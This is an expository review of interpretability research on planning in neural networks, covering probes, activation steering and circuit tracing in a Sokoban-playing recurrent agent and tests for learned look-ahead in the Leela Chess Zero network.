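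This correlation is weaker evidence than it may appear, because many abilities improve together early in training. Bush and colleagues recognise part of this problem, so they also measured how much each version's probe score rose between the first and fifteenth ticks. This rise also correlated with the number of extra levels solved. So the benefit from thinking time appears when the network starts to refine its decoded plans, not merely when it starts to have them. Neither comparison can establish causation.

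### Rerouting the agent

To test for cause and effect, Bush and colleagues steered the network by adding the probes' weights to its memory at chosen squares.

They built two kinds of level, each with a short and a long route. In the first, the player has to walk to the region that contains the boxes and can take either route. In the second, three boxes stand next to targets and the fourth can take either route. For each kind, they made 25 designs, then reflected and rotated them to get 200 levels. The unedited agent takes the short route.

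At every step, the experimenters added the probe weights for "never" to the agent's activations at the squares on the short route. They also added the weights for the direction that leads onto the long route, either at the first square of that path until the player had made that move, or at the box's starting square until the box had. They counted a success only if the agent solved the whole level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random probe weights scaled to a similar size.

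| Layer edited | Player's route, trained probes | Player's route, random weights | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained probes beat the random weights in every case, but some of the random scores are high enough to need explaining. For the player's route, the scores of the five sets of random weights had a standard deviation of 33 to 38 percentage points, so some sets must have worked often and others hardly at all. Apparently, many kinds of disturbance on the short path can push the player onto the long one. The box routes in the third layer give the clearest result, since random weights almost never succeeded there.

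The danger-map explanation could also account for the effect of the "never" part of the edit, because the network might treat such a square as one to avoid for any reason. Bush and colleagues therefore ran the test with only the direction part. Success fell in both kinds of level, but it fell far more when the edit was meant to change the player's route than when it was meant to change the box's. This suggests that much of the effect on the player came from avoidance. Rerouting a box depends more on the stored direction, which a map of dangerous squares would not contain.

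Editing more squares of the long route helped when the edits were weak and hurt when they were strong.

Another test used edits to improve the agent's play instead of worsening it. Bush and colleagues used 200 Cutoff levels, the family that includes the corridor position. The agent solved most of these levels when it had thinking time and none when it didn't. They then withheld the thinking time and inserted part of the solution into its activations. In the corridor position, one kind of edit would mark target a as a square that the player will enter moving right, and the other would mark box 1's square with "up". Both kinds enabled the agent to solve levels that it otherwise failed.

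This is stronger evidence of planning than the rerouting, because the edit supplies one arrow and the agent has to find the remaining pushes itself. The effect depended on the layer. In layer 2, marking the player's path worked well, while marking the box's push did no better than random weights. In layer 3, marking the box's push worked much better than marking the player's path. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between planned routes in layer 2, or between layers 2 and 3, and updates the box routes in layer 3. If so, an arrow through the corridor added in layer 3 comes too late to affect the box that blocks the corridor.

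### Steering on hard levels

On levels designed to test these edits, the agent always has a workable second option. Taufeeque and colleagues asked whether the same kind of edit works on the hard set, where most wrong moves hurt the agent's performance. They trained their own DRC(3,3) and used probes that read 192 numbers at each square, taken from the memory and output of all three layers. They left out the first five steps of each episode because the plan is still forming then.

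Instead of adding a fixed amount, they made the smallest change that brings the probe's score for the desired label up to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) × max(0, α − h·p)

Here h stands for the activations the probe reads, p for the probe's weights for the label, and h·p for the label's current score. Suppose there are only two activations, with h = (1, 1) and p = (3, 4). The current score is 3 + 4 = 7, which is 23 short of the goal of α = 30. The squared length of p is 9 + 16 = 25, so the formula adds 23/25 = 0.92 times p to h. This gives h′ = (1 + 2.76, 1 + 3.68) = (3.76, 4.68), and the new score is 11.28 + 18.72 = 30.

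Adding p, as Bush and colleagues do, would give (4, 5) and a score of 32, which is almost the same. The methods differ more if h starts at (6, 5). The score would then already be 38, so the formula would not change the activations, whereas adding p would raise the score to 63. For directions, Taufeeque and colleagues also set the scores of the four competing labels to zero, so that the old plan does not remain beside the new one. They say they needed this method to see any effect on hard levels.

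They measured how often an edit changed the agent's action in the intended way. In the best-case measure, they tried all three alternative directions at each point and counted a success if at least one worked without an obvious deadlock.

| Probe | F1 when reading | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box directions | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent directions | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
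| Next target to fill | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The box probe predicts moves up to about 50 steps ahead with more than 90% accuracy, and editing the activations along its direction works about half the time. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore regard the sequence of box movements as the plan. They attribute many of the failed edits to naive deadlocks. An edit tends to fail if it would push a box against a wall and the rest of the plan requires the box to move away from that wall.

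This explanation is plausible, but the best-case score adds little support for it. Three independent attempts, each with a 49.3% chance of success, would succeed at least once in 87% of cases. For the agent directions, the same calculation gives 20%. Both figures are close to what Taufeeque and colleagues measured, so having three chances could account for most of the difference between the average and the best case. The average of 49.3% is the better estimate of how reliably an edit works.

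### Why the two sets of results differ

The gap is widest for the player's movements, where Bush and colleagues report success above 90% and Taufeeque and colleagues report 7.1%. Differences in the tests can explain much of this gap. Bush and colleagues gave the agent a second path that solved the level and blocked every square of the first path throughout the episode. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square of the player or box, which left the rest of the stored plan in place, and they tried to steer the agent in a direction that often didn't help solve the level.

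The measures of success also differ. One is whether the agent solves a level by the long route, and the other is whether its action follows the edit. The first is stricter in one respect, because it requires many correct moves, but an edit that has no effect at first still counts as a success if the agent eventually takes the long route. The handcrafted-level results also include a comparison with random weights that the hard-level results lack, so readers cannot subtract the same baseline from both.

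The probes' training data explains less of the gap than it might seem to. Bush and colleagues trained and tested the earlier probes on ordinary unfiltered levels, although Taufeeque and colleagues describe them as tested on toy levels. Bush and colleagues used handcrafted levels for the interventions and the examples of plan formation.

Both studies find that the network stores the directions of future box pushes at the squares where they will happen, and that changing this information changes what the agent does. The two networks differed in training and input format. The studies are not fully independent, because Adrià Garriga-Alonso worked on both, but together they are strong evidence against the view that the DRC picks each move by a rule that ignores later ones. The evidence for the player's directions is weaker. The player has to stand behind a box to push it, so its path follows largely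 from the box routes, and a probe could read that path well even if the network relied mainly on the box directions.

The probes reveal much less about how the network chose its plan. On one hard level, Taufeeque and colleagues saw one box's route change from a plausible first version to the one the agent used, which suggests that the network considers more than one plan over time. But they found no probe that could read a value for each plan, and in this study, no mechanism that compared plans held at the same time. Failing to find them is only weak evidence that the network has no such values or mechanism.

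### Larger boards and other networks

If the network plans by applying the same local rules at every square, those rules should work on a board of any size. The original DRC cannot run on other board sizes, because its last stage takes activations from exactly ten by ten squares, counting the outer wall. Taufeeque and colleagues removed that stage and used probes to read the next action from the recurrent layers, which have no fixed size. The altered agent solved levels considerably larger than those in training, including one of 13 by 17 squares from the XSokoban collection.

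This is further evidence against memorisation, since the network was not trained on boards of that size. It also shows that the activations contain enough information to play the game, because the probes now select the moves. It does not distinguish search from refinement, since both could use local rules that transfer across board sizes.

Other versions of the DRC give similar results. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a DRC with nine layers and one tick per move, and in one with one layer and nine ticks. Taufeeque and colleagues find that their main results also hold for the DRC(1,1).

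The ResNet is a more demanding comparison because it has no memory and no repeated ticks. Bush and colleagues report evidence that a ResNet also plans in Sokoban. Taufeeque and colleagues find a causally represented plan in theirs, but none of their other main findings carry over. This is to be expected, because a network without memory has to work out its plan again from each new board and cannot use a loop or a thinking step to improve on its last attempt. Refining a plan over several steps therefore depends on the DRC's recurrent design, but storing a plan that affects behaviour does not.

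There is little evidence from outside Sokoban. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC on Mini PacMan, a small version of the arcade game, and used probes to look for similar labels. They call these results preliminary, and reading activations without changing them cannot show that the agent uses what the probe finds. Sokoban also suits this method unusually well because its plans fit onto a grid, and its boxes and targets are obvious places for a route to start and end. Bush and colleagues say it remains an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

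### The choice of concepts

One objection to the whole procedure is that the researchers decided in advance what a plan in Sokoban would look like, and then found it. Two people with different ideas of a plan might train different probes and interpret the same activations differently.

The scores for alternative labels partly support the objection. Bush and colleagues tried labels that record only whether the player will enter a square again, or whether a box will leave it, without the direction. The probes scored slightly higher on these than on the directional labels. Single-square probes scored somewhat lower on labels for the direction in which the player leaves a square, or in which a box arrives on it, but could still decode them. Probing alone therefore cannot identify which set of labels the network uses, because any label that correlates with the network's actual representation will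 score well.

Interventions help rule out some formats, because a label that merely correlates with the plan should steer the agent poorly, as the agent directions did on hard levels. The timed list of moves also failed, which suggests that researchers can't find just any format they look for. But these checks would miss anything in the network that no one has thought to look for, which might include the order in which it will move the boxes.

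In a recent experiment, AI agents chose the concepts. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave groups of six agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether such networks form internal plans. The agents worked in Station, an environment where they propose research directions, run experiments and read each other's papers. They had no access to the web or to the original study. Du and Chung had divided Bush and colleagues' findings into 11 items beforehand, and they counted an item only if the agents' final report stated it and supported it with evidence.

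Over three runs, the agents recovered an average of 8.33 items, or 75.8%. They found nearly all of the probing results (99.1%), but fewer of the results on how plans form (63.9%) and on interventions (60.5%). They did not recover bidirectional planning. Two other AI research systems recovered between 6% and 19%. Du and Chung attribute these low scores partly to unsuitable probing targets those systems chose early on. This is consistent with the objection that the result depends on a good first guess.

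The agents arrived at similar concepts without instructions, which is mildly reassuring, but this is not an independent rediscovery. Stephen Chung is an author of both papers, and the agents analysed a network that he and Du supplied instead of training a new one. The language models behind the agents may also have been trained on the original findings, since that paper appeared in April 2025 and some of the models have knowledge up to January 2026. Du and Chung acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, but point out that the other systems and direct questioning recovered little, and that a remembered claim gets no credit without a supporting experiment. However, a model that partly remembered the right concepts would be able to choose the right experiment, and that experiment would produce real evidence.

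## Tracing how the Sokoban agent builds its plan

A probe can find a plan in a network's activations, but it doesn't show how the network made the plan. In a June 2025 draft, *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues traced much of that process through the weights of the DRC(3,3) from the 2024 study. Taufeeque and colleagues published the work at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, dropping "search" from the title.

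An intervention shows what happens on the levels tested. The weights are the same on every level, so an explanation based on them should also hold on untested levels. The explanation for the DRC is partial, but it covers most of the steps between the picture of the board and the agent's next move.

### Path channels

Each of the three layers outputs 32 numbers for every square. A channel is one of these numbers taken across the whole board, like a map with one value per square. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and found that many of them mark future moves. In a "box down" channel, for example, a square has a high value if the agent will later push a box down off it. They call the channels that hold such directions path channels. A planned route is a trail of squares, each marked with the direction that leads to the next.

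| Group | Channels | What the channels mark | Edits that changed the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Direction in which a box will leave the square | 86.3% |
| Player movement | 10 | Direction in which the player will leave the square | 53.2% |
| Combined path | 29 | A mixture of two or more directions | Not reported |
| Next move, on the player's square | 4 | The player's next move | 98.9% |
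| Next move, on all squares | 4 | The same move, copied across the board | 99.7% |
| Objects | 8 | Mainly targets, sometimes boxes or the player | Not reported |
| No label | 21 | Unclear | Not reported |

The box, player and combined groups make up the 59 path channels. Many of the maps are shifted by a square or two relative to the board, and some mark a planned move with a negative value, so anyone reading the activations has to correct for the shift and the sign.

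Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps and others cover about 10 to 50 steps ahead, so the network can store two directions for the same square. Suppose one box has to be pushed right from a square, and another box later has to be pushed down from it. The short-term "right" channel holds the first push, and a long-term "down" channel holds the second. While "right" is active, it suppresses the short-term "down" channel. Once the agent has pushed the first box right, the suppression ends and the stored "down" moves into the short-term channel. The earlier probes' labels covered only the next push off each square, so those probes could not have revealed the later one.

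Taufeeque and colleagues assigned the labels by inspection, then tested them by predicting each channel's values from the current board and the agent's later moves. For the box-movement channels, these predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with the actual values, compared with 0.21 for predictions from the current board alone. The labels fit the combined path channels less well, with a correlation of 0.48.

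Clearing the stored values of all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%. Clearing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, and clearing the 37 non-path channels reduced it by 10.5%. The path channels therefore hold most of the lasting information, although the other channels hold some. Because the test cleared channels in groups, it does not confirm the label of any single channel.

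### Building a route from both ends

To see how the network fills these channels, Taufeeque and colleagues made a level in which one box has two equally good routes to its target. The box in the smaller position below also has two equally good routes. The box is 1, the target is a and the player is @. On the other two boards, v marks a planned push down and > marks a planned push right.

```
Start       Down first    Right first
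######      ######        ######
#@...#      #@...#        #@...#
#.1..#      #.v..#        #.>>v#
#..#.#      #.v#.#        #..#v#
#...a#      #.>>a#        #...a#
######      ######        ######
```

The box needs two pushes down and two to the right. The wall in the middle leaves only these two ways to do it in four pushes, and each takes the player seven moves.

The network starts by marking the two ends of each route. Its encoder, which converts the picture into numbers, has no nonlinear step, so Taufeeque and colleagues could combine its weights with those of the next layer into one filter that covers nine by nine squares. For a "down" channel, this filter raises the values on squares at or below a box and on squares above a target. For a "right" channel, it raises them at or to the right of a box and to the left of a target. In the small position, the box's own square gets both "down"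 and "right", the square above the target gets "down", and the square to the target's left gets "right". Because the filter reaches a few squares, it could mark most of both routes at once on a board this small. On longer routes, the recurrent layers have to mark the squares in between.

The agent builds its plan with kernels, small sets of weights through which one channel's values affect neighbouring squares in the same or another channel. One straight kernel raises "down" on a square if the square above already has a high "down" value, which continues a route forwards from a box. Another works in the opposite direction and continues a route backwards from a target. Turn kernels connect two directions. For example, a high "down" value on one square raises "right" on the square below, where the box would arrive.

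In the small position, "down" spreads from the box's square to the one beneath it, and "right" spreads leftwards from the target along the bottom row. The wall below the corner stops "down" from spreading further, and a turn kernel joins the two pieces. The route that starts by going right forms the same way. Straight kernels have larger weights than turn kernels, so a path tends to continue straight until something stops it.

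The straight kernels alone would carry a path through walls and past targets, but the encoder and the channels that mark objects cancel the spread by adding negative values at those squares. A similar signal removes moves that the agent has already made. When a new picture arrives, the encoder detects the new position of the player or box and adds a value with the opposite sign to the plan's.

Bush and colleagues had seen arrows grow from boxes and targets at the same time, and the kernels explain how that happens. The kernels also encode the fact that a box pushed down arrives on the square below. In their June 2025 draft, Taufeeque and colleagues called the kernels a transition model, which is a model of how actions change the situation. They changed this to "part of a learned transition model" in the published abstract. The narrower wording fits better because the kernels encode where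 a box or the player goes, but not what the rest of the board looks like afterwards.

The neat pattern of a straight or turn kernel is an average over many kernels. Taufeeque and colleagues also show the individual kernels that connect "box down" channels, and most lack that pattern. Path extension therefore seems to depend on many irregular kernels acting together, which makes it harder to be sure the average leaves nothing out.

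Taufeeque and colleagues also tested the network on boards much larger than those in training. On a 40-by-40 level, the values along a path faded as the path grew, and the plan died out after 10 to 15 squares. They then multiplied the kernels that maintain and update the layers' outputs by 1.2, without retraining. This let the network solve the 40-by-40 level, although it had previously failed even the 30-by-30 version. The largest zig-zag level it could solve also grew from 15 by 15 to 25 by 25. With a factor of 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop and values elsewhere changed chaotically.

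This success supports the idea that paths spread through these weights and need enough strength to do so. But scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well than scaling all the kernels between the layers' outputs, which suggests that the path channels don't account for the whole effect.

### Abandoning a dead end

The extension kernels carry both positive and negative values, so the network can drop a path it has started. Taufeeque and colleagues traced an example on a 20-by-20 level. A path grew backwards from the target until it reached a junction, where it could go straight on or turn. The straight kernels had larger weights, which gave the straight option a much higher value, so the path went straight on, turned at one wall and ran into another. There the network produced a strongly negative value, which the kernels carried back along the path to the junction. This weakened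 the straight option, and the path turned at the junction instead. The new path then met the one coming from the box.

If the negative value causes this retreat, removing it should leave the bad path in place. The experimenters tested this by making the values at the blocking wall positive, and the network produced a route straight through the wall.

Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the intervention on examples from 512 levels. They looked for steps where a planned move lost more than half its value just after a neighbouring square in the same channel had turned negative, and made the negative value positive. This prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term channels. They suggest that the short-term rate is lower because negative values in those channels also help the agent choose between directions and avoid deadlocks, and they expect that filtering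 out such cases would raise it. The test establishes the mechanism in cases that already looked like backtracking, but it doesn't measure how many of the agent's revisions happen this way.

### Leaving one direction

In the small position, the two complete routes conflict only on the box's square, where "down" and "right" are both active. The short-term path channels inhibit each other at every square, and a slightly stronger direction suppresses the others. Taufeeque and colleagues call this winner-takes-all selection.

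A simplified version with invented weights shows how it can break a tie. Let d and r be the values of "down" and "right" on the box's square, and let each update be

d_new = 1.6d − r

r_new = 1.5r − d

If the values for "down" and "right" both start at 0.50, they become 0.30 and 0.25 after one update, 0.23 and 0.08 after two, and 0.29 and −0.12 after three. "Right" becomes inactive only because "down" supports itself with a slightly larger weight. The DRC's weights have the same kind of bias toward "down" over "right". The DRC also passes the sums through a function that limits them to a fixed range.

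In the level with two routes, both were visible by the network's second tick. By the sixth, the network had selected one direction on the box's square, although it kept extending other parts of the paths until about the eighth. When Taufeeque and colleagues set the kernels between the "box down" and "box right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active, which shows that these kernels make the selection.

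The network sometimes keeps the longer of two routes. In another level, a box had one route of 13 squares and one of 7. The experimenters wrote both into the network's starting activations, leaving out the last two squares of each. The network completed both and kept the longer one, because straight kernels completed it and it reached the target with a higher value. When the experimenters left out three squares of the long route and two of the short one, the network kept the short route.

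In normal play, the network usually finds short routes because paths grow at a steady rate and a short one connects first. Once a route is complete, it suppresses later ones, which could also explain why Bush and colleagues' agent sometimes kept its old route after a wall disappeared and opened a shorter one.

### From the plan to the next move

The agent still has to turn the planned box pushes into moves for the player. Kernels copy each push from the box channels into the player channels, shifted to the square where the player has to stand. For a push down, that is one square above the box. The player channels' own straight kernels find a path from the player to that square. This fits Bush and colleagues' inference that the box routes come first.

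Four more channels, one for each direction, pick out the planned move on the player's current square. Another four copy the result to the whole board, and the final stage of the network turns it into an action.

Taufeeque and colleagues checked this chain by editing channels at 10,000 steps to make the agent take a different move. Edits to the eight next-move channels almost always worked. This confirms the channels' labels but is weak evidence of planning, because these channels come just before the output. Edits to the box channels worked in 86.3% of cases, which is comparable with the 2024 box probe's best-case score of 82.5%, since the margins of error overlap.

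The score improved much more clearly for the player's movements, rising from 20.7% with the probe to 53.2% with the channels. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to steps where the player is pushing a box, when the player channels don't affect the move. So the earlier probe did poorly partly because it failed to isolate the right activations.

### Whether the network searches

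The 2024 study concluded with low confidence that the DRC does not search, because it found no correlation with A*, saw no competing plans active at the same time, and could not find a value for each plan.

Taufeeque and colleagues looked for such values by training probes to predict the network's estimate of future reward from its activations. Probes that used activations from the whole board explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation in this estimate, depending on the layer. Search would require a separate value for each option, so they also trained probes on one square at a time and checked whether squares on different routes had different values. These probes explained 41.0% to 79.2% of the variation, and maps of their predictions showed no such differences.

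A probe that read only the average of each channel did almost as well as the probe for the whole board, accounting for 95.2% to 99.5%. Taufeeque and colleagues think both probes scored well by indirectly counting the squares on the player's planned path, since each step reduces the reward by 0.1 and the number of steps left largely determines the future reward.

The failure of the single-square probe is weak evidence against search. The probe was trained to predict the network's one estimate per step, which is for the agent's current situation. The training data didn't include values for routes the agent later rejected, so the probe could easily miss any values the network assigns to alternatives.

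The 2025 work found competing plans active at the same time, at least in the level with two routes. There are hints of this on ordinary levels too. In their notes on individual channels, Taufeeque and colleagues describe one that marks all possible paths to the targets. Another seems to hold alternative paths, and ablating it makes some solutions slightly longer. These notes are informal and give no indication of how often the network holds complete alternatives.

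In the draft, Taufeeque and colleagues also made a new proposal, that the strength of a path's activations is itself the path's value. Obstacles lower this strength, the kernels pass the change along the path, and the strongest path survives. The draft compares the network with classical search programs, which have four main components.

| Component of a classical search | Closest counterpart in the DRC |
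|---|---|
| A representation of each future position | None found; the network stores directions on squares |
| A model of what each action does | Kernels that encode where a box or the player goes next |
| A rule for what to explore next | Straight before turning, with a pull towards nearby boxes and targets |
| A value for choosing between plans | The strength of the path's activations |

The last row matters most. Path strength resembles a value because it carries information about whether a path is blocked, and because changing it changes which path survives. However, it also depends on things unrelated to how good the outcome would be, such as whether a route starts down or right and how far it has faded. It does not include the route's length, although the agent is penalized for every step. The cleanest test for search would be to lower an option's value while leaving its route unchanged.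 If this account is right, nobody can do that in the DRC, because the same number represents both the plan and its supposed value.

A defender of the search interpretation can answer that some genuine search programs have no such value either. Breadth-first search extends all paths at the same rate and returns the first that reaches the goal, which is close to what happens when the DRC's shortest path connects first. In their ICLR 2026 talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues use a definition of search that requires only that an algorithm consider many plans and pick the best by some criterion. Connecting first, with the strongest activation, could be that criterion. The 2024 definition is stricter because it requires the system to evaluate the predicted outcomes of plans.

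The wording of the claim has changed along with these arguments. The June 2025 draft has "learned search" and "value function" in its title. Taufeeque and colleagues use neither phrase in the published abstract, where they refer instead to a "bidirectional planning-like algorithm" and "a form of backtracking". The abstract contains no new result against search, so the change looks like a more careful description of much the same mechanism. In the talk, they go further, claiming to have identified "sort of a value function" and presenting the network as an internal optimiser.

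For a single box, the evidence supports search in the loose sense. The network builds several partial routes, drops those that run into obstacles and keeps one. This goes beyond repairing a single draft plan, and the low-confidence conclusion of 2024 no longer holds in its original form. But search under the stricter definition remains unproven, because nobody has shown that the network compares complete solutions to a level or predicts the positions they would lead to.

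### What the tracing leaves out

The distinction between one box and the whole level matters because Sokoban is hard mainly when boxes interfere with each other. In the corridor position, the greedy plan fails because box 1 would cut the player off from box 2. Negative values from walls cannot reveal this, since neither box's route runs into a wall. Winner-takes-all selection cannot reveal it either, since it only compares directions on the same square. Taufeeque and colleagues mention learned rules that prevent deadlocks, but they do not trace how these rules work.

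They found that the network handles each box separately and does not represent a whole future state, such as the board after a given push. This can cause failures. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level on which the agent tries indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target. Bush and colleagues saw the same conflict in their agent's plan on another level, but it disappeared within five ticks, so some mechanism must resolve conflicts between boxes at least some of the time.

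The order of the pushes is also unexplained. The agent sometimes moves one box part of the way, switches to another and then returns to the first, which saves steps. Long-term and short-term channels keep two pushes across the same square in order, but they don't explain when the network switches boxes. In other cases, moving the player by one square or slightly changing an obstacle changes the network's plan for no apparent reason.

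The 21 unlabelled channels may contain some of the answers. Taufeeque and colleagues call them "not very useful" in one part of the draft, but write elsewhere that they are sometimes important and seem to matter on harder levels. They are confident that these channels affect the agent's moves only through the short-term path channels, because several of those predict the next action almost perfectly. An unlabelled channel could still change which path the agent chooses, and that is where an unknown evaluation of the board would enter the plan.

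These findings all come from one trained network. Taufeeque and colleagues are fairly confident that other DRC(3,3) networks trained on Sokoban learn the same algorithm, since independently trained versions perform similarly and also benefit from thinking time. Similar performance is weak support for that claim, because different mechanisms can produce it. The researchers also expect that networks with other designs, such as transformers, may learn a different algorithm.

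## Testing for look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a transformer-based chess engine built to win games, not to help researchers study planning. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) reported that its transformer represents a move the player will make later and uses it to choose the current move. This counts as look-ahead even if the network doesn't compare several lines of play.

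### The network without its search

In normal play, Leela combines its network with Monte Carlo tree search, a hand-written program that explores possible continuations. The network has two outputs. Its policy head gives each legal move a probability, and its value head estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The search repeatedly follows a line of moves from the current position until it reaches a new position, which the network then evaluates. At each point along the line, the search takes the move with the highest value of

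Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through the move, and P is the policy head's probability for the move. N is the number of visits to all moves in that position, n is the number of visits to this move, and c is a number that grows slowly. The search therefore begins with moves that have a high policy probability and relies more on the evaluations as visits accumulate. When the search ends, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

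Jenner and colleagues switched the search off and studied the policy network, which computes move probabilities from a position in a single forward pass. Any look-ahead therefore has to happen within that pass. The network has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. A bot that uses a slightly smaller network of this kind, also without search, has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, well above most amateurs.

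The search still shaped the network during training. An earlier Leela network had played games with the search, and the policy head learned to match the share of visits each move received. If 600 of 800 visits went to one move, for example, the target for that move was 75%. Unlike the Sokoban agent, Leela's policy network learned to imitate the results of an explicit search, so its look-ahead is not evidence that planning can develop from reward alone. However, the targets contained only the final shares, not the lines the search had explored, so the network had to learn its own way to predict them in one pass.

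The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token. Every layer has 24 attention heads, each of which moves information between squares. A move's final score depends only on the activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on, its target square. This suggested to Jenner and colleagues that the network might also store information about future moves on those moves' starting and target squares.

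Experimenters made an early attempt to find planning in a chess model from AlphaZero, the DeepMind system whose design Leela follows. They started from a different guess, that a network would store the positions it was considering in the same format as the current position. They trained a decoder to reconstruct the current board from the activations after the first layer, and the board after the chosen move from the last layer before the two outputs. When they applied the decoder to the layers in between, it often produced the current board with pieces added or missing, apparently at random. Some layers gave valid queen moves, but not consistently.

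The same method had recovered intermediate patterns from a small network that predicted the number of living cells in the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation. The experimenters concluded that the chess model either does not search or stores its plans in a more abstract form. The negative result is little evidence about whether the model looks ahead through individual moves, because a network can represent "rook to h4" without storing the other 60 or so squares of the later board.

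### Puzzles with a hidden third move

Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the first move is the player's, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the player's next move. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook move.

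The experiments used about 22,500 puzzles, filtered from a set of 900,000 Lichess puzzles. For a puzzle to be kept, Leela had to give at least 50% probability to each of the player's moves in the winning line when that move was due. A much smaller network, with 390,000 parameters, had to give each of these moves no more than 10%, a condition meant to exclude puzzles that simple heuristics can solve. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was nearly forced.

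Patching requires a second board for each puzzle. Jenner and colleagues generated many small changes to the original board, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece. They kept those that reduced Leela's probability for the winning move to less than 10% but hardly affected the small network. They then patched activations from the changed board into the run on the original board, one square and one layer at a time.

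They measured the effect in log-odds. If the correct move has probability p, its log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). The log-odds are ln(0.9 / 0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.20 at p = 0.9 and ln 1 = 0 at p = 0.5, so a drop in probability from 0.9 to 0.5 lowers the log-odds by 2.20. The same drop in log-odds takes a probability of 0.5 to 0.1, but it takes 0.99 only to about 0.92.

The change in log-odds suits a network that turns scores into probabilities. If an intervention lowers one move's score by 2.20 and leaves the others unchanged, that move's log-odds fall by the same amount, whatever its starting probability. But a fall in log-odds does not show whether the network would play a different move.

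In layer 10, patching the target square of the third move lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect in each puzzle from any square other than the changed square and the targets of the first and third moves. These effects averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

The important square also changed from layer to layer. In the early layers it was the square that differed between the two boards, in the middle layers it was the third move's target, and in the late layers it was the first move's target. One would expect this order if the network worked out the third move and then used it to choose the first. The opponent's reply had no similar effect of its own. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles, or that removing it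 doesn't make the first move look worse.

### Cutting attention between squares

If the network uses the third move to choose the first, information has to travel from the third move's target square to the first move's. Jenner and colleagues found that the output of one attention head, L12H12, mattered more than that of any other head. An attention head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, each of which sets how much information one square takes from another. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest entry in L12H12 was the one that sets how much the first move's target takes from the third move's.

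Setting this single entry to zero lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect. This is a large effect for one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention entries, but it describes only the most strongly affected puzzles. In most puzzles, the network either depended less on this entry or had other ways to pass on the information.

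A second ablation affected more puzzles. Many of Leela's heads connect squares that a particular piece could move between, and Jenner and colleagues identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could carry information about what a rook on h4 would attack. The researchers therefore cut the connections out of h4 in all the rook heads, except the one to the square the rook comes from. They used only puzzles whose winning line continues beyond the third move, so that the move had further consequences to work out.

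In 60% of these puzzles, the log-odds fell by at least 1.5. Cutting the heads for other pieces, or the connections from a random square, had little effect. This is good evidence that the network uses information about what the right kind of piece could do from the future square, but it doesn't show that the network works out the whole position after the rook's move.

### Reading the third move

The third test was a probe based on the way attention works. It takes the activations at the first move's target, t, and at every other candidate square, y, and gives each candidate the score

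(U h_y) · (V h_t)

where h_y and h_t are the two sets of activations and U and V are learned tables of weights. The actual probe also has a learned constant. The square with the highest score is the predicted target of the third move. A second probe of the same kind then predicts which square the piece comes from.

Jenner and colleagues report that this method predicts the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, although their layer-by-layer results are for the target square. Accuracy was highest after layer 12. Probes trained on a copy of the network with random weights reached only 15%, so the information comes from what Leela learned, not from the probe alone.

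The three tests support each other: the future move can be decoded with a probe, patching shows that its target square matters, and the ablations suggest how the information reaches the present decision. But patching and the ablations only remove or disrupt information. In Sokoban, Bush and colleagues inserted part of a route into the agent's activations, and the agent completed it. An equivalent test in chess would be to write a different third move into Leela's activations and see whether Leela switches to a first move that prepares it.

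Without such a test, a learned tactical pattern could still explain the results. The network could have learned that giving up a knight on g6 is good when a rook can reach h4 and the enemy king has no escape. Patching h4 would disrupt this pattern too. The pattern still counts as look-ahead under the definition used here if it represents the rook's later move and the choice of first move depends on that representation, but not if h4 is just one feature of the present board that makes the sacrifice attractive. The probe and the rook-head test favour the look-ahead reading, since they connect the square to a particular later move by a particular piece.

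### What the choice of puzzles does to the claim

The selected puzzles are 2.5% of the original set, which contains only positions with one winning line. The results therefore show that look-ahead can occur in Leela, but not how often it occurs in ordinary games. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that their findings hold for every position, and they did not tune their filters to improve the results of the three tests.

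The filters also make the third move easier to predict. If the opponent had several good replies, the best third move would depend on which one the opponent chose, and no probe could score 92%. Requiring Leela to solve the puzzle removes cases in which it may have looked ahead along a wrong line. Both filters make sense for detecting a mechanism, but the 92% does not measure Leela's general accuracy at foreseeing its own moves.

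If the small network fails to solve a puzzle, that is only a rough sign that the puzzle needs look-ahead. Leela has about 280 times as many parameters and could have learned far more complicated heuristics. The filter excludes only heuristics simple enough to fit into a small network, so the case against more complicated ones depends on the interventions.

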